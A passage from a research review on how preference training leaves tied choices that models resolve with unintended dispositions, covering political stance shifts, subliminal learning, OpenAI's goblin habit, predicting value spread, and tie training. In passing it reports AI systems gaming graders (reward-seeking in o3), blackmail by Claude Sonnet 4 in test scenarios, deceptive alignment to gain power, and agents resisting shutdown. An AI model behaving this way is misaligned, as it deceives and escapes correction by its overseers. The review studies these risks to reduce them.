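|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Immigration, support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
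| Climate change, support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate change, oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which seems too mild for a shift of 27 points. With the same preference data, SimPO made answers on climate change more supportive, while DPO moved some of them toward opposition. One would expect this difference if the labels barely constrained the stance and the details of the algorithm helped determine it, although chance may explain part of the difference.

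To test whether the data or the algorithms limited the changes, the researchers took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each. When they labeled the supportive answers as chosen, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. PPO still changed the model very little, which they attribute to its KL penalty, and the shifts were larger when the penalty was smaller.

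One objection is that demonstrations settle these choices before preference training begins. If 72 percent of the relevant demonstrations are neutral, the training signal favors neutrality, and a neutral model has no leftover disposition in the strict sense. The objection is correct about the whole training process. However, the people who assembled WildChat and Alpaca mainly wanted models to follow instructions, so the data included stances that no one had chosen.

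This evidence shows that preference training on widely used open datasets leaves many political stances nearly tied. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about the values they want and may build training data to match. Those documents cannot cover every choice, but nobody outside the companies has measured how many value-laden choices the companies' training data leave open.

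### When a disposition counts as a value

A model that answers "California" whenever someone asks for a US state has a stable disposition, but that isn't enough to say it values California. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action and become most apparent under challenge.

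For a language model, this idea suggests three tests:

- **Consistency.** The model's choices fit together across many situations. A model that values candor would be frank about a weak manuscript and about a weak business plan.
- **Trade-offs.** The model gives up something else it favors, and gives up less of it as the price rises. It would accept some loss of warmth for the sake of candor.
- **Persistence under rewording.** The model makes the same choice when someone rephrases the question, swaps the order of the options or replaces a survey with an ordinary conversation.

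These are tests of behavior, so a model could pass them without any feelings or awareness.

The most direct evidence for consistency comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025). It tested whether a model's stated preferences, shown by its choices across varied scenarios, fit a utility function. Such a function assigns a number to each outcome so that the model picks the outcome with the higher number. More capable models appeared to have more coherent preferences.

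Coherence on this scale would be unlikely to arise by chance. Three outcomes form three pairs, which allow eight possible patterns of choice. Six of these are consistent, so a model that chose at random would look consistent 75 percent of the time. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and random choices among them would be fully consistent only about once in ten million tries.

Coherence alone does not prove that a model's choices reflect values. A model that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would fit a utility function perfectly. To rule this out, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the outcomes the same.

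Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise this problem for surveys that measure which culture's values a model shares. They tested three assumptions behind such surveys: that the results reflect the model rather than the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. Their results count against relying on these surveys, and they call for systematic robustness checks.

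The two studies are compatible. One concerns whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, and the other concerns whether its measured preferences stay the same when the format or topic changes. A model could rank outcomes very consistently in one format and differently in another.

Test format matters especially for leftover dispositions because many of them are probably slight. If a test has no option for "equally good", a model that treats two outcomes alike must still pick one, as a rater must on Anthropic's eight-point scale. A slight preference could then produce the same answer every time and look like a strong one. Adding an option for indifference would show whether the model would give up anything for the outcome it picks.

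Liu and colleagues tested whether trained values persist under pressure. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a message into the conversation in which the model seemed to have already abandoned its values, and checked whether its next answer returned to them. Models held to their values better when the six had similar representations inside the network (a correlation of 0.43). So persistence comes in degrees, and a value may be more durable when it fits with the others a model has learned. The researchers trained these values deliberately, and nobody has run the same test on a disposition left behind by a tie.

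The dispatcher experiment comes closer to testing a trade-off, because the charter-trained model that had seen conflicting examples acted as if it would depart from the charter for a large enough gain. Reward models' preferences for agency or communion also persisted across 54 prompts, but those prompts were close variations on one question. So some dispositions that arise from ties pass part of the test for a value, but it is still a conjecture that they commonly pass all of it.

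### Owls in the numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a model's preferences affect choices that seem unrelated to them. For example, a student model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the teacher's preference came from an instruction in its prompt and that the student saw only the numbers.

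In a later version of the task, the teacher received a few three-digit numbers and continued the list. The researchers kept only answers made up of numbers and separators, trained the student on about 10,000 of them, and asked it to name its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning.

The transfer worked mainly when the teacher and the student had started as the same model. Blank and colleagues explain this with a steering vector, the direction in which an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations. The shift makes the teacher talk about the animal, but it also slightly changes which digits the teacher picks. A student built on the same network can predict those digits better by learning the same shift, which also makes it favor the animal. In a different network, the shift that matches the digits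 may be unrelated to animals.

They tested this explanation by removing the direction from the teacher's activations as it generated numbers. The student then acquired almost none of the preference, even though the instruction was still there. The student did acquire the preference when they took away the instruction and added the direction by hand. In another test, the directions they had found in OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

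Users have no reason to prefer one list of arbitrary numbers to another, so the teacher was choosing among tied options, and its preference for an animal helped break the tie. The experiment therefore supports the premise that a disposition can influence choices unrelated to its subject. But the researchers instructed the teacher to have that preference, so the experiment does not show that leftover dispositions have the same effect.

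In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) object that the transfer is fragile. It was strongest at intermediate ranks of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation. The untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 percent when tested without a system prompt.

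Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. They also found that it requires an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, because a few very large gradients otherwise overwhelm the consistent signal from the teacher. Both groups worked with small open models, whereas Cloud and colleagues had found reliable transfer in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. The objection makes subliminal learning look like an unreliable way for preferences to pass between models, but it does not affect the finding that the teacher's preference changed the numbers.

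### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's commercial models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

The company traced much of it to "Nerdy", an optional personality. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. By these figures, goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

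The reward favored goblins within the Nerdy personality, though nobody had intended it to, so there was no tie. The reward did not apply outside that personality, yet mentions of goblins rose there by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI concludes that the style carried over from one condition to the other, and adds that a feedback loop may have reinforced it. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as demonstrations, so a verbal habit can enter the next round of training data. A search of the demonstrations for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins or gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

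The goblin case is good evidence that a habit can spread to situations where no reward encouraged it, but it is poor evidence about values, since nothing indicates that the models would have given up accuracy or anything else to mention a goblin. The owl and goblin cases show that dispositions can affect behavior beyond the choices that produced them. It is unclear how often this happens or whether value-like dispositions spread as readily as verbal tics.

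### Counting the goals that fit

One theoretical argument for expecting unintended values is that many different goals would lead a model to behave well in training, and developers intended only a few of them. If training is equally likely to produce any of these goals, it will probably produce an unintended one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed arguments of this kind in a 2023 report on whether models might fake good behavior in training to gain power later.

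Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay that the same reasoning would imply that networks do no better than chance on cases they haven't seen. Suppose a network must learn yes-or-no answers for 20 cases and sees ten of them in training. There are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one is entirely right. If all were equally likely, the network would get about half of the unseen cases right. Real networks usually do much better, so training must strongly favor some solutions over others. Counting solutions without knowing how strongly training favors each one reveals little about which one it will find.

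The reply defeats an argument that simply counts possible solutions, but it does not show that training favors the ones developers intended. Networks do well on unseen cases that resemble the training cases, but two tied rules behave identically on all such cases and differ only out of distribution. The mouse that went to the corner had learned a simple rule that worked in every new maze of the kind it trained on, but it was not the rule its developers intended. A bias toward simple solutions can explain why networks don't just memorize, but it need not favor going to the cheese over going to the corner.

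The counting argument also fits poorly with the premise that developers cannot foresee how a disposition will spread. At most, it shows that a model's goals will probably differ from the intended ones. If the weights are regular, researchers could measure them and predict the difference. Several recent studies have tried to find out whether they can.

### Attempts at prediction

Researchers have had some success with narrow predictions. Blank and colleagues predicted which preferences a teacher model would pass to a student through number sequences. For 16 animals, they measured how strongly the teacher's steering vector changed an untrained model's stated favorite, then trained a student on each teacher's numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector's effect and the amount of transfer had a correlation of 0.75. For four animals, the vector had no effect on the untrained model and the preference did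 not transfer. The peacock was an exception, with a strong vector but no transfer after two passes through the data. After ten passes, the preference transferred about as well as the vector had suggested.

Predicting how one value affects others is harder. In the largest attempt so far, Liu and colleagues drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and fine-tuned four base models to follow one value at a time. They then measured how far each model had moved toward or away from the other values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values led to different actions.

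Let $a$ be how closely the starting model follows some other value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ how closely it follows it after training. The effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5 because it closes half of the gap to 1, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5 because it removes half of the starting value. The researchers computed this score for 49 trained values and all 66 measured ones, using both DPO and fine-tuning on demonstrations.

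They then tried to predict the results from information available before training. Similarity between the values' descriptions was nearly useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the model's internal activations as it acted on each value and reached 0.45. No method that gives each pair of values a single similarity score could have exceeded 0.89, because training on one value may affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

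Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ranks that each method accounts for, which is about 0.3 percent for descriptions and 20 percent for activations, out of a possible 79 percent. A developer who relied on the wording of the listed values would therefore learn almost nothing about side effects. One who examined the network would do considerably better but would still miss most of them. Rank correlations also measure only how well a method orders effects by size, so a developer could not use them alone to tell whether a particular side effect will be dangerous.

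Predictions may improve, because the pattern of similarities between values was much the same across all the models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84. If different models organize values in similar ways, measurements on one model may help predict how values spread in another.

Reinforcement learning raises a related question, namely which traits become more common as training goes on. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer it with a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let $s$ measure how far an answer shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that can be judged from the text alone, the average level $T$ changes by

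$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

If a fifth of a model's answers mention a goblin, and a training step makes those answers 5 percent more likely on average, their share rises from 20 to 21 percent. This calculation does not use the reward. A trait can spread because it accompanies rewarded answers, or because it appears in the more common of two equally rewarded answers, which plain gradient ascent favors.

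Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints from a user. They rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half of the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test, and the equation closely tracked the change. The behaviors were again not equally rewarded. With four options, a hint that is right half of the time is more accurate than a guess, so a model that is poor at arithmetic gets more reward by following it.

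The equation is seriously limited as a forecast because $\omega$ is known only after the step has been taken. Developers can use it to explain how much a trait has grown and to monitor a trait they have thought to measure, but not to predict at the start of training which traits will grow. It also covers only the answers to the prompts in question, so it could describe the rise of goblins in answers to ordinary users but not explain why rewards for the Nerdy personality had caused it.

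Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to identify those causes. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. In that model, reward-seeking needs more varied training to take over when its starting probability is lower, and a plot of the required variety against that probability is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

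In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to reproduce the finding that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader. The experiment used Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in many ways, so the result does not refute the original finding. But it shows that nobody can yet assume the trend will occur in a new model.

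Other researchers acknowledge how little they can predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) begin by noting that the field lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history shapes its behavior in new settings. They studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

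Lindsey's observation concerns values that stayed in a narrow context when developers were trying to spread them. That is a failure, even though a disposition that stays narrow does little harm. In OpenAI's case, a habit meant for one personality spread to the rest. Because developers fail in both directions, it is hard to rely on any general rule about how far a disposition will spread. Still, saying that developers "cannot foresee" the spread overstates the evidence. They can predict some effects by measuring the right things inside the network, with accuracy that is low but far from zero.

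### Whether large quirks get trained away

Even if models acquire unpredictable values, developers may notice the harmful ones and remove them. The online post *Calibrating indifference* argues that training should gradually overpower any large quirk, because intended preferences should correlate with reward much more strongly than random ones. Its author, a self-described beginner, still worries about these quirks.

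Recent evidence supports this objection. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including privacy violations. For all ten, Claude found a fix that improved scores on the relevant tests without making the models less capable. If automated researchers can do this easily, a known problem may not last long.

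A fix of this kind requires a test that reveals the problem, however, and nobody can build that test until someone suspects the disposition. OpenAI checked for goblins only because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked for the words to be included in a review of verbal tics. The company first saw the pattern in November 2025 but found the cause only after the pattern had grown with GPT-5.4. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It showed the same pattern, and the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool. A subtle slant in a model's advice could last longer, because it is harder to notice than a conspicuous, harmless word.

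Developers could find such a lean more easily if they knew what to count. Suppose a model used to recommend the cautious option in half of all close decisions and now recommends it in 55 percent. A test with about 1,600 answers from each version would usually detect the change. Without such a test, nobody would notice it, because each answer would look reasonable. If a million people a week asked for advice on such decisions, the shift would change about 50,000 answers a week. Whether that is harmful depends on the decisions and on whether the caution is misplaced.

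*Calibrating indifference* offers two replies of its own. One is that removing a quirk may require developers to discourage behavior they want. To stop a model from writing about weddings, for example, they might have to weaken its reward for cheerfulness. The goblin case partly supports this. The reward signal that favored creature words was the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. The company removed that signal and retired the personality, though it also took the narrower step of filtering creature words out of its training data.

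The other reply is a thought experiment in which an advanced model cares so much about owls that it would sacrifice a billion people for one, but its training questions never involve this preference. The model might pass the preference on to its successors through innocent-looking text. The example shows that training on ordinary questions cannot remove a preference that never affects the answers. But it assumes that a preference could become that strong without affecting them, and no experiment has produced such a preference. The findings on system prompts and low-rank training also suggest that inheritance through innocent-looking text would be unreliable.

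More realistic concerns come from the side effects of traits that developers wanted. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and considerably less accurate, including on users' factual questions, where mistakes have consequences. The most serious case involving a gap in the training signal is probably Claude Sonnet 4's use of blackmail in artificial test scenarios. Later training greatly reduced this behavior.

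Hidden values may also become harder to notice. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers will therefore have less written reasoning to check when they want to know why a model made a choice. This does not make hidden values more likely, but it weakens one way for developers to find them.

There is therefore good evidence that some side effects of training matter, but it is a conjecture that a true tie has produced a value with serious effects outside a test. No experiment has taken a single disposition that arose from a tied choice, tested it for consistency and under trade-offs and rewording, and traced it to an effect that the developers failed to predict and would have wanted to prevent. Researchers planted the preference for owls, training rewarded the mentions of goblins, and the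 political stances came largely from demonstrations. Reward-seeking in o3 may be the best candidate for such a study, but grading errors in its training could have rewarded the habit directly.

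## Training for indifference and choosing the tie-breaker

A developer who finds a tie can train the model to be indifferent between the tied behaviors, for example by giving the same score to a reply with a list and an equally good reply without one. Alternatively, the developer can deliberately choose the tie-breaker. Indifference is fine for lists but a poor goal for candor, since a developer who wants candid advice does not want a model that would just as readily flatter.

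### How correct labels can reward the wrong feature

Training for indifference may be needed because ordinary training does not always produce it. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) proves that under certain conditions DPO gives weight to spurious features no matter how much data it has. The result also applies to the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

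They describe each answer by a list of numerical features and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them. Causal features, such as accuracy, make an answer better, while spurious features only accompany better answers. Let $d$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and $\tilde\theta$ the change that training makes to the weights. If the score gaps, multiplied by $\beta$, stay well below 1, training settles where

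$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[d], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[d\,d^{\top}]$$

The theorem states that the spurious part of $\tilde\theta$ is "generically" nonzero if chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average, or if differences in that feature correlate with differences in quality. The proof requires that no combination of spurious features tracks the causal ones perfectly. The researchers' online post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, also assumes, in the developer's favor, that no label points to the worse answer and that the supply of pairs is unlimited.

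Correct labels can teach a model to value lists because a label records which answer won but not by how much. The equation above gives the least-squares weights, which come as close as possible to giving every chosen answer the same lead. Suppose two kinds of correctly labeled pairs are equally common. In the first, the chosen answer is 1 point better and has a list that the other lacks. In the second, it is 2 points better and neither answer has a list. Weights of 0.5 on quality and 0.5 on lists give every chosen answer a lead of exactly 1, so the model values a list as much as one point of quality.

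The word "generically" allows for exceptions, including the case where raters choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes and respond only to quality. These raters pick the worse of two nearly equal answers almost half the time, so their choice rates indicate how large each gap in quality is. If the model can represent quality correctly, the best fit to unlimited labels from such raters puts no weight on lists, even if lists and quality usually go together. Labels that always favor the better answer don't show how large the gap is. The theorem is therefore more worrying for developers who clean up their labels, or whose raters share a habit, than for those whose raters make random mistakes on close calls.

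A spurious weight does no harm while the correlation lasts. If lists stop correlating with quality after training, the model will favor worse answers that contain them. More data from the same source cannot prevent this, because the weight is part of the best fit to that data, not a sampling error.

### Labeling a tied pair both ways

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy. A developer adds pairs of equally good answers to the preference data and gives them balanced labels, either by picking the winner at random or by including each pair twice, once with each answer as the winner. The loss function stays the same.

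Write $m$ for the current lead of answer A over answer B. The ordinary loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ when A is the winner and $\log(1+e^{m})$ when B is. For a pair labeled both ways, the total loss and its slope are

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}) + \log(1+e^{m}), \qquad \frac{d\ell_{\text{tie}}}{dm} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

The slope is positive when A leads, negative when B leads and zero only at $m = 0$, so training moves the lead toward zero from either side. The two labels don't cancel when one option leads, because the label that favors the trailing option always pushes harder. If A leads by 2 points, the label that favors A pushes the lead up with a strength of 0.12, while the label that favors B pushes it down with a strength of 0.88.

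A and B have the same causal features, so any difference in their scores must come from spurious ones. In the example with lists, suppose a third of the data consists of ties in which one answer has a list and the other does not. The weights become 0.56 on quality and 0.22 on lists, so a list is worth 0.4 points of quality instead of 1.

For a simple case in which spurious features vary equally in every direction, Moya and colleagues show that the spurious weights shrink to at most this fraction of their former size:

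$$\frac{\alpha \lambda_0}{\alpha \lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much spurious features differ within ordinary pairs and within ties, respectively. If $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, making 10 percent of the data ties reduces the weights to about 64 percent of their value without ties, and making 30 percent ties reduces them to about 32 percent.

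A model trained to score two answers equally can still produce one more often than the other. In DPO, an answer's score is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so when two answers score equally, the policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model writes lists nine times as often as plain paragraphs, a policy trained perfectly on ties between the two will too. Tie training can stop preference data from adding a bias toward lists, but it doesn't remove any bias from earlier training.

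### Tests with reversed correlations

Moya and colleagues first checked their predictions on linear models, where ties reduced the spurious weights about as much as predicted. They then trained a small neural network on causal and spurious features mixed together so that the inputs did not show which were which. In the test, they reversed the correlation between spurious features and quality. Without ties, accuracy stayed at about 25 percent whether the network had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the network was relying on the spurious features. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70 percent once the training set had 32,000 pairs.

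The third test used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model that had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees were spurious features, which did not affect quality but had a 0.99 correlation with it in the 5,000 training pairs. The researchers added ties until 30 percent of the data were ties. In the "informative" ties, one hotel had the best possible spurious features and the other the worst. In the other ties, the two hotels' spurious features differed little.

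| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With other ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

In a separate series of runs, using ties for 10 percent of the data raised accuracy under reversal by 11 points, half the gain from using them for 50 percent.

The models with ties had also seen more data, which could explain some of the improvement. The post cites two results against this explanation. Informative ties did better than the other ties, although both groups had the same number of examples, and extra ordinary pairs had not helped the neural network. The first result is stronger evidence because it comes from the same language model and task.

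The neural-network and hotel tests both made the spurious features unusually easy for a model to rely on. Few features of real answers have a 0.99 correlation with quality, and the neural-network test gave its main spurious feature much less random noise than the causal ones. The results show that tie training can counteract a severe bias that a developer has built in. Nobody has yet shown that it reduces flattery or wordiness in a model trained on real preference data, and the researchers name this as the next step.

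### Finding pairs that are really equal

Moya and colleagues argue that the method doesn't require two answers to be exactly equal in quality, which nobody could confirm because true quality is hidden. It is enough for the answers in each pair to differ much less in quality than in spurious features. The tests with the neural network and the hotels already used such near-ties, but Moya and colleagues have not proved how much inequality the method can tolerate.

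Collecting such pairs could be cheap. The post suggests letting human or AI raters mark two answers as about equally good. According to the post, some companies seem to do this already but discard the tied pairs before training. They could be discarding a lot of data, since users of arena websites call 30 to 40 percent of comparisons a draw. A developer could also ask a model to vary an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and have raters check the results.

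Judges who share the bias are a harder problem. Suppose a judge unknowingly treats a list as worth 0.2 points of quality. The pairs this judge calls equal will tend to be ones in which the answer without a list is 0.2 points better. Training the model to be indifferent between those answers moves it toward valuing a list at 0.2 points too. This would still improve a model that valued a list at a full point, and slower, more careful judges would improve it further. But tie training cannot correct a bias that even the most careful judges have.

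According to the post, assigning random labels to nearly equal answers takes less work and is less risky than asking the judge which is slightly better and training on that, because spurious features are most likely to sway such close calls. Random labels do not require the judge to pick a winner.

Developers can also build pairs in which the better answer has less of a spurious feature. These pairs push the feature's weight down harder than ties do. If the feature gives the wrong answer a lead of 0.2 points, one label against it pushes with a strength of 0.55, compared with 0.10 for a tie labeled both ways. At a lead of 2 points, the figures are 0.88 and 0.76. But a developer has to know about a feature to build pairs against it, and too many pairs against lists, for example, would make the model penalize lists. Ties stop pushing when the weight reaches zero, and a varied collection of ties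 can reduce weights on features that nobody has noticed.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent on it, since $\tanh(0) = 0$. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to get the same benefit from fewer ties. They first train a model on ordinary pairs alone, then look for the ties that would change it most.

The more exact of their two methods estimates each tie's influence, which is how much a little training on that tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on spurious features. Ties differ in how strongly they affect this reliance, and training on some would increase it. Estimating influence requires gradients and the curvature of the loss, which take a lot of computation for a language model. The simpler method picks the ties with the largest lead in either direction. If spurious differences follow a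 bell curve, the expected influence of a tie with lead $m$ is proportional to $m \tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a lead of 2 should help about 76 times as much as one with a lead of 0.2.

On a version of the hotel task, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1 percent with 500 ties chosen by the low-compute method and 74.6 percent with 500 chosen at random. In a second task, the researchers inserted emojis into pairs of safe and unsafe answers so that the safe answer usually had more of them, then reversed the pattern in the test. Accuracy was 68.4 percent with the low-compute method and 59.3 percent with random selection. The advantage shrank as the selection grew to include most of the available ties.

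In these experiments, the researchers made the ties themselves by swapping a hotel's irrelevant details or deleting emojis. If raters had instead judged which pairs were equal, selection by lead could backfire. A large lead may reflect a spurious preference in the model or a real difference in quality that the rater missed. The method cannot distinguish between these cases, so it would pick out the raters' worst mistakes along with the most useful ties. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves constructing reliable ties to future work.

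### Rewarding random choice

Tie training acts on scores, whereas *Calibrating indifference* proposes acting on behavior, by rewarding a model for choosing evenly wherever people do not care. Some tasks, such as putting words in random order or naming an integer from 0 to 99, could be judged only across many answers. When raters find two ordinary answers equally good, training would teach the model to give each half the time. A KL penalty, by contrast, pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior. MARA and inverse probability scaling aim for similar evenness among answers scored by a reward model or checking program.

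The proposal rests on the experiment in which a teacher model's love of owls affected the numbers it wrote. If hidden preferences affect arbitrary choices, a model whose arbitrary choices are truly random may have no such preferences. But random choices are weak evidence that preferences are absent. A model could learn to give each integer equally often when asked for one and keep its preference everywhere else, much as training against one blackmail scenario left other misbehavior in place. Its answers could also be evenly spread overall while each number still depended on the ones before it, and the teacher's preference might be encoded in that dependence. The author admits to high uncertainty and reports no experiment.

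Elliott Thornley, who worked on both papers about tie training, had earlier used random choice for a different purpose. He and other colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds before they were shut down. An agent could press a button to delay the shutdown, which let it choose between a short run and a long one. Its reward depended on what share it collected of the coins available in a run of that length, and was reduced each time it repeated a length. If each repetition reduced the reward by a tenth, a third long run would earn 81 percent as much as a first short run for the same share of coins. The agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect coins effectively in both kinds of run.

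The hope is that an agent with no preference about when it shuts down will not put effort into preventing it. Developers would create this tie deliberately, because a preference for either earlier or later shutdown could be dangerous. But choosing at random is only indirect evidence of indifference. These agents varied their choices because repetition reduced their reward, and a more capable agent might do the same in training and still resist shutdown in settings where repetition doesn't reduce reward.

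### When random choice is a bad answer

Even odds make sense when any option would do and variety has some value, as with names for a character in a story, but they make less sense when choices have to fit together. A programmer may be equally happy with either of two naming conventions but still want the model to use the same one in every file.

Fairness can also require consistency. Suppose two ways of marking an essay are equally defensible, one stricter about structure and the other about evidence. A model that picks between them at random would give identical essays different grades. Students would have grounds for complaint even though each grade was reasonable by itself.

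Training for indifference does the most harm when raters are evenly split because they disagree. Suppose half of them want a frank answer about a poor prognosis and half want a gentle one. Treating the two answers as a tie in training would teach the model that the difference doesn't matter, even though nearly everyone cares about it a great deal. Patients would then get the wrong manner half the time, although the model could have asked which they preferred. Before training for indifference, developers would have to check that raters are indifferent rather than divided, for example by asking each rater how strong their preference is.

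### What developers shape and what they leave alone

Developers who want to choose the tie-breaker can write down the values they want and train on documents and demonstrations that explain them, as in the midtraining experiments. They then have to decide which traits to choose and which to leave to chance.

Anthropic's constitution says the company must decide when to actively shape Claude's attitudes and when to let ordinary training data and generalization settle them. It denies that the second option is automatically truer, safer or more up to Claude, but allows that it may sometimes be right. Anthropic is still working out its policy, and accepts that doing nothing is also a choice for which it is responsible. This is the right view of a tie, since a model that must answer will break the tie somehow, even if its developer doesn't choose how. The constitution gives no rule for deciding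 which traits to shape and which to leave to ordinary training.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) states that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations that instructions do not cover. The new Model Spec is organized around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update adds defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms, and removes much of the detailed guidance on style.

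Retiring the guidance on style leaves more of those choices to raters, reward models and the pretraining prior, unless OpenAI settles them another way. This is probably harmless for most wording, though the goblins began as a matter of style. The five values cover far more situations than a list of style rules, but they do not rank every pair of options. For example, a frank reply about a weak business plan and an encouraging one can both be honest and caring.

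Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the new examples for having overdetermined answers, which teach little about hard cases. In this report's terms, an example whose answer follows from all five values leaves those values tied. A model could learn the answer by caring about honesty or about harm, and the example would not show which should take priority when they conflict. The dispatcher experiment suggests that examples of conflict teach much more, since 164 of them outweighed a large body of documents. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, current models do not yet fully reflect the updated spec, and OpenAI is exploring new ways to train them on its principles.

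### Who should decide when people disagree

According to Newsroom America, under the new Model Spec OpenAI sets the rules and boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This order works well for disputes of taste. Whether an answer should be brief or detailed mainly concerns the person reading it, and a new subsection of the Spec explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's picture of what that person wants. A model that adapts to each user might satisfy both halves of a divided group of raters, which no single tie-breaker could do.

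Adapting to the user works less well for political and moral disputes. A model that inferred each user's politics and argued accordingly would please nearly all users but inform few of them. Some answers also affect people outside the conversation, such as the employees of a manager who asks how to handle layoffs.

If a developer leaves such disputes to raters, the people it happened to hire make the decision, and they rarely know that they are deciding anything beyond which of two responses is better.

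A company can decide more deliberately. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Some people will rightly object that this reticence is itself a position. But a model fine-tuned on WildChat also tended toward neutrality, without anyone choosing it. The advantage of a written rule is that critics can read it, test whether the model follows it, and argue for a different one.

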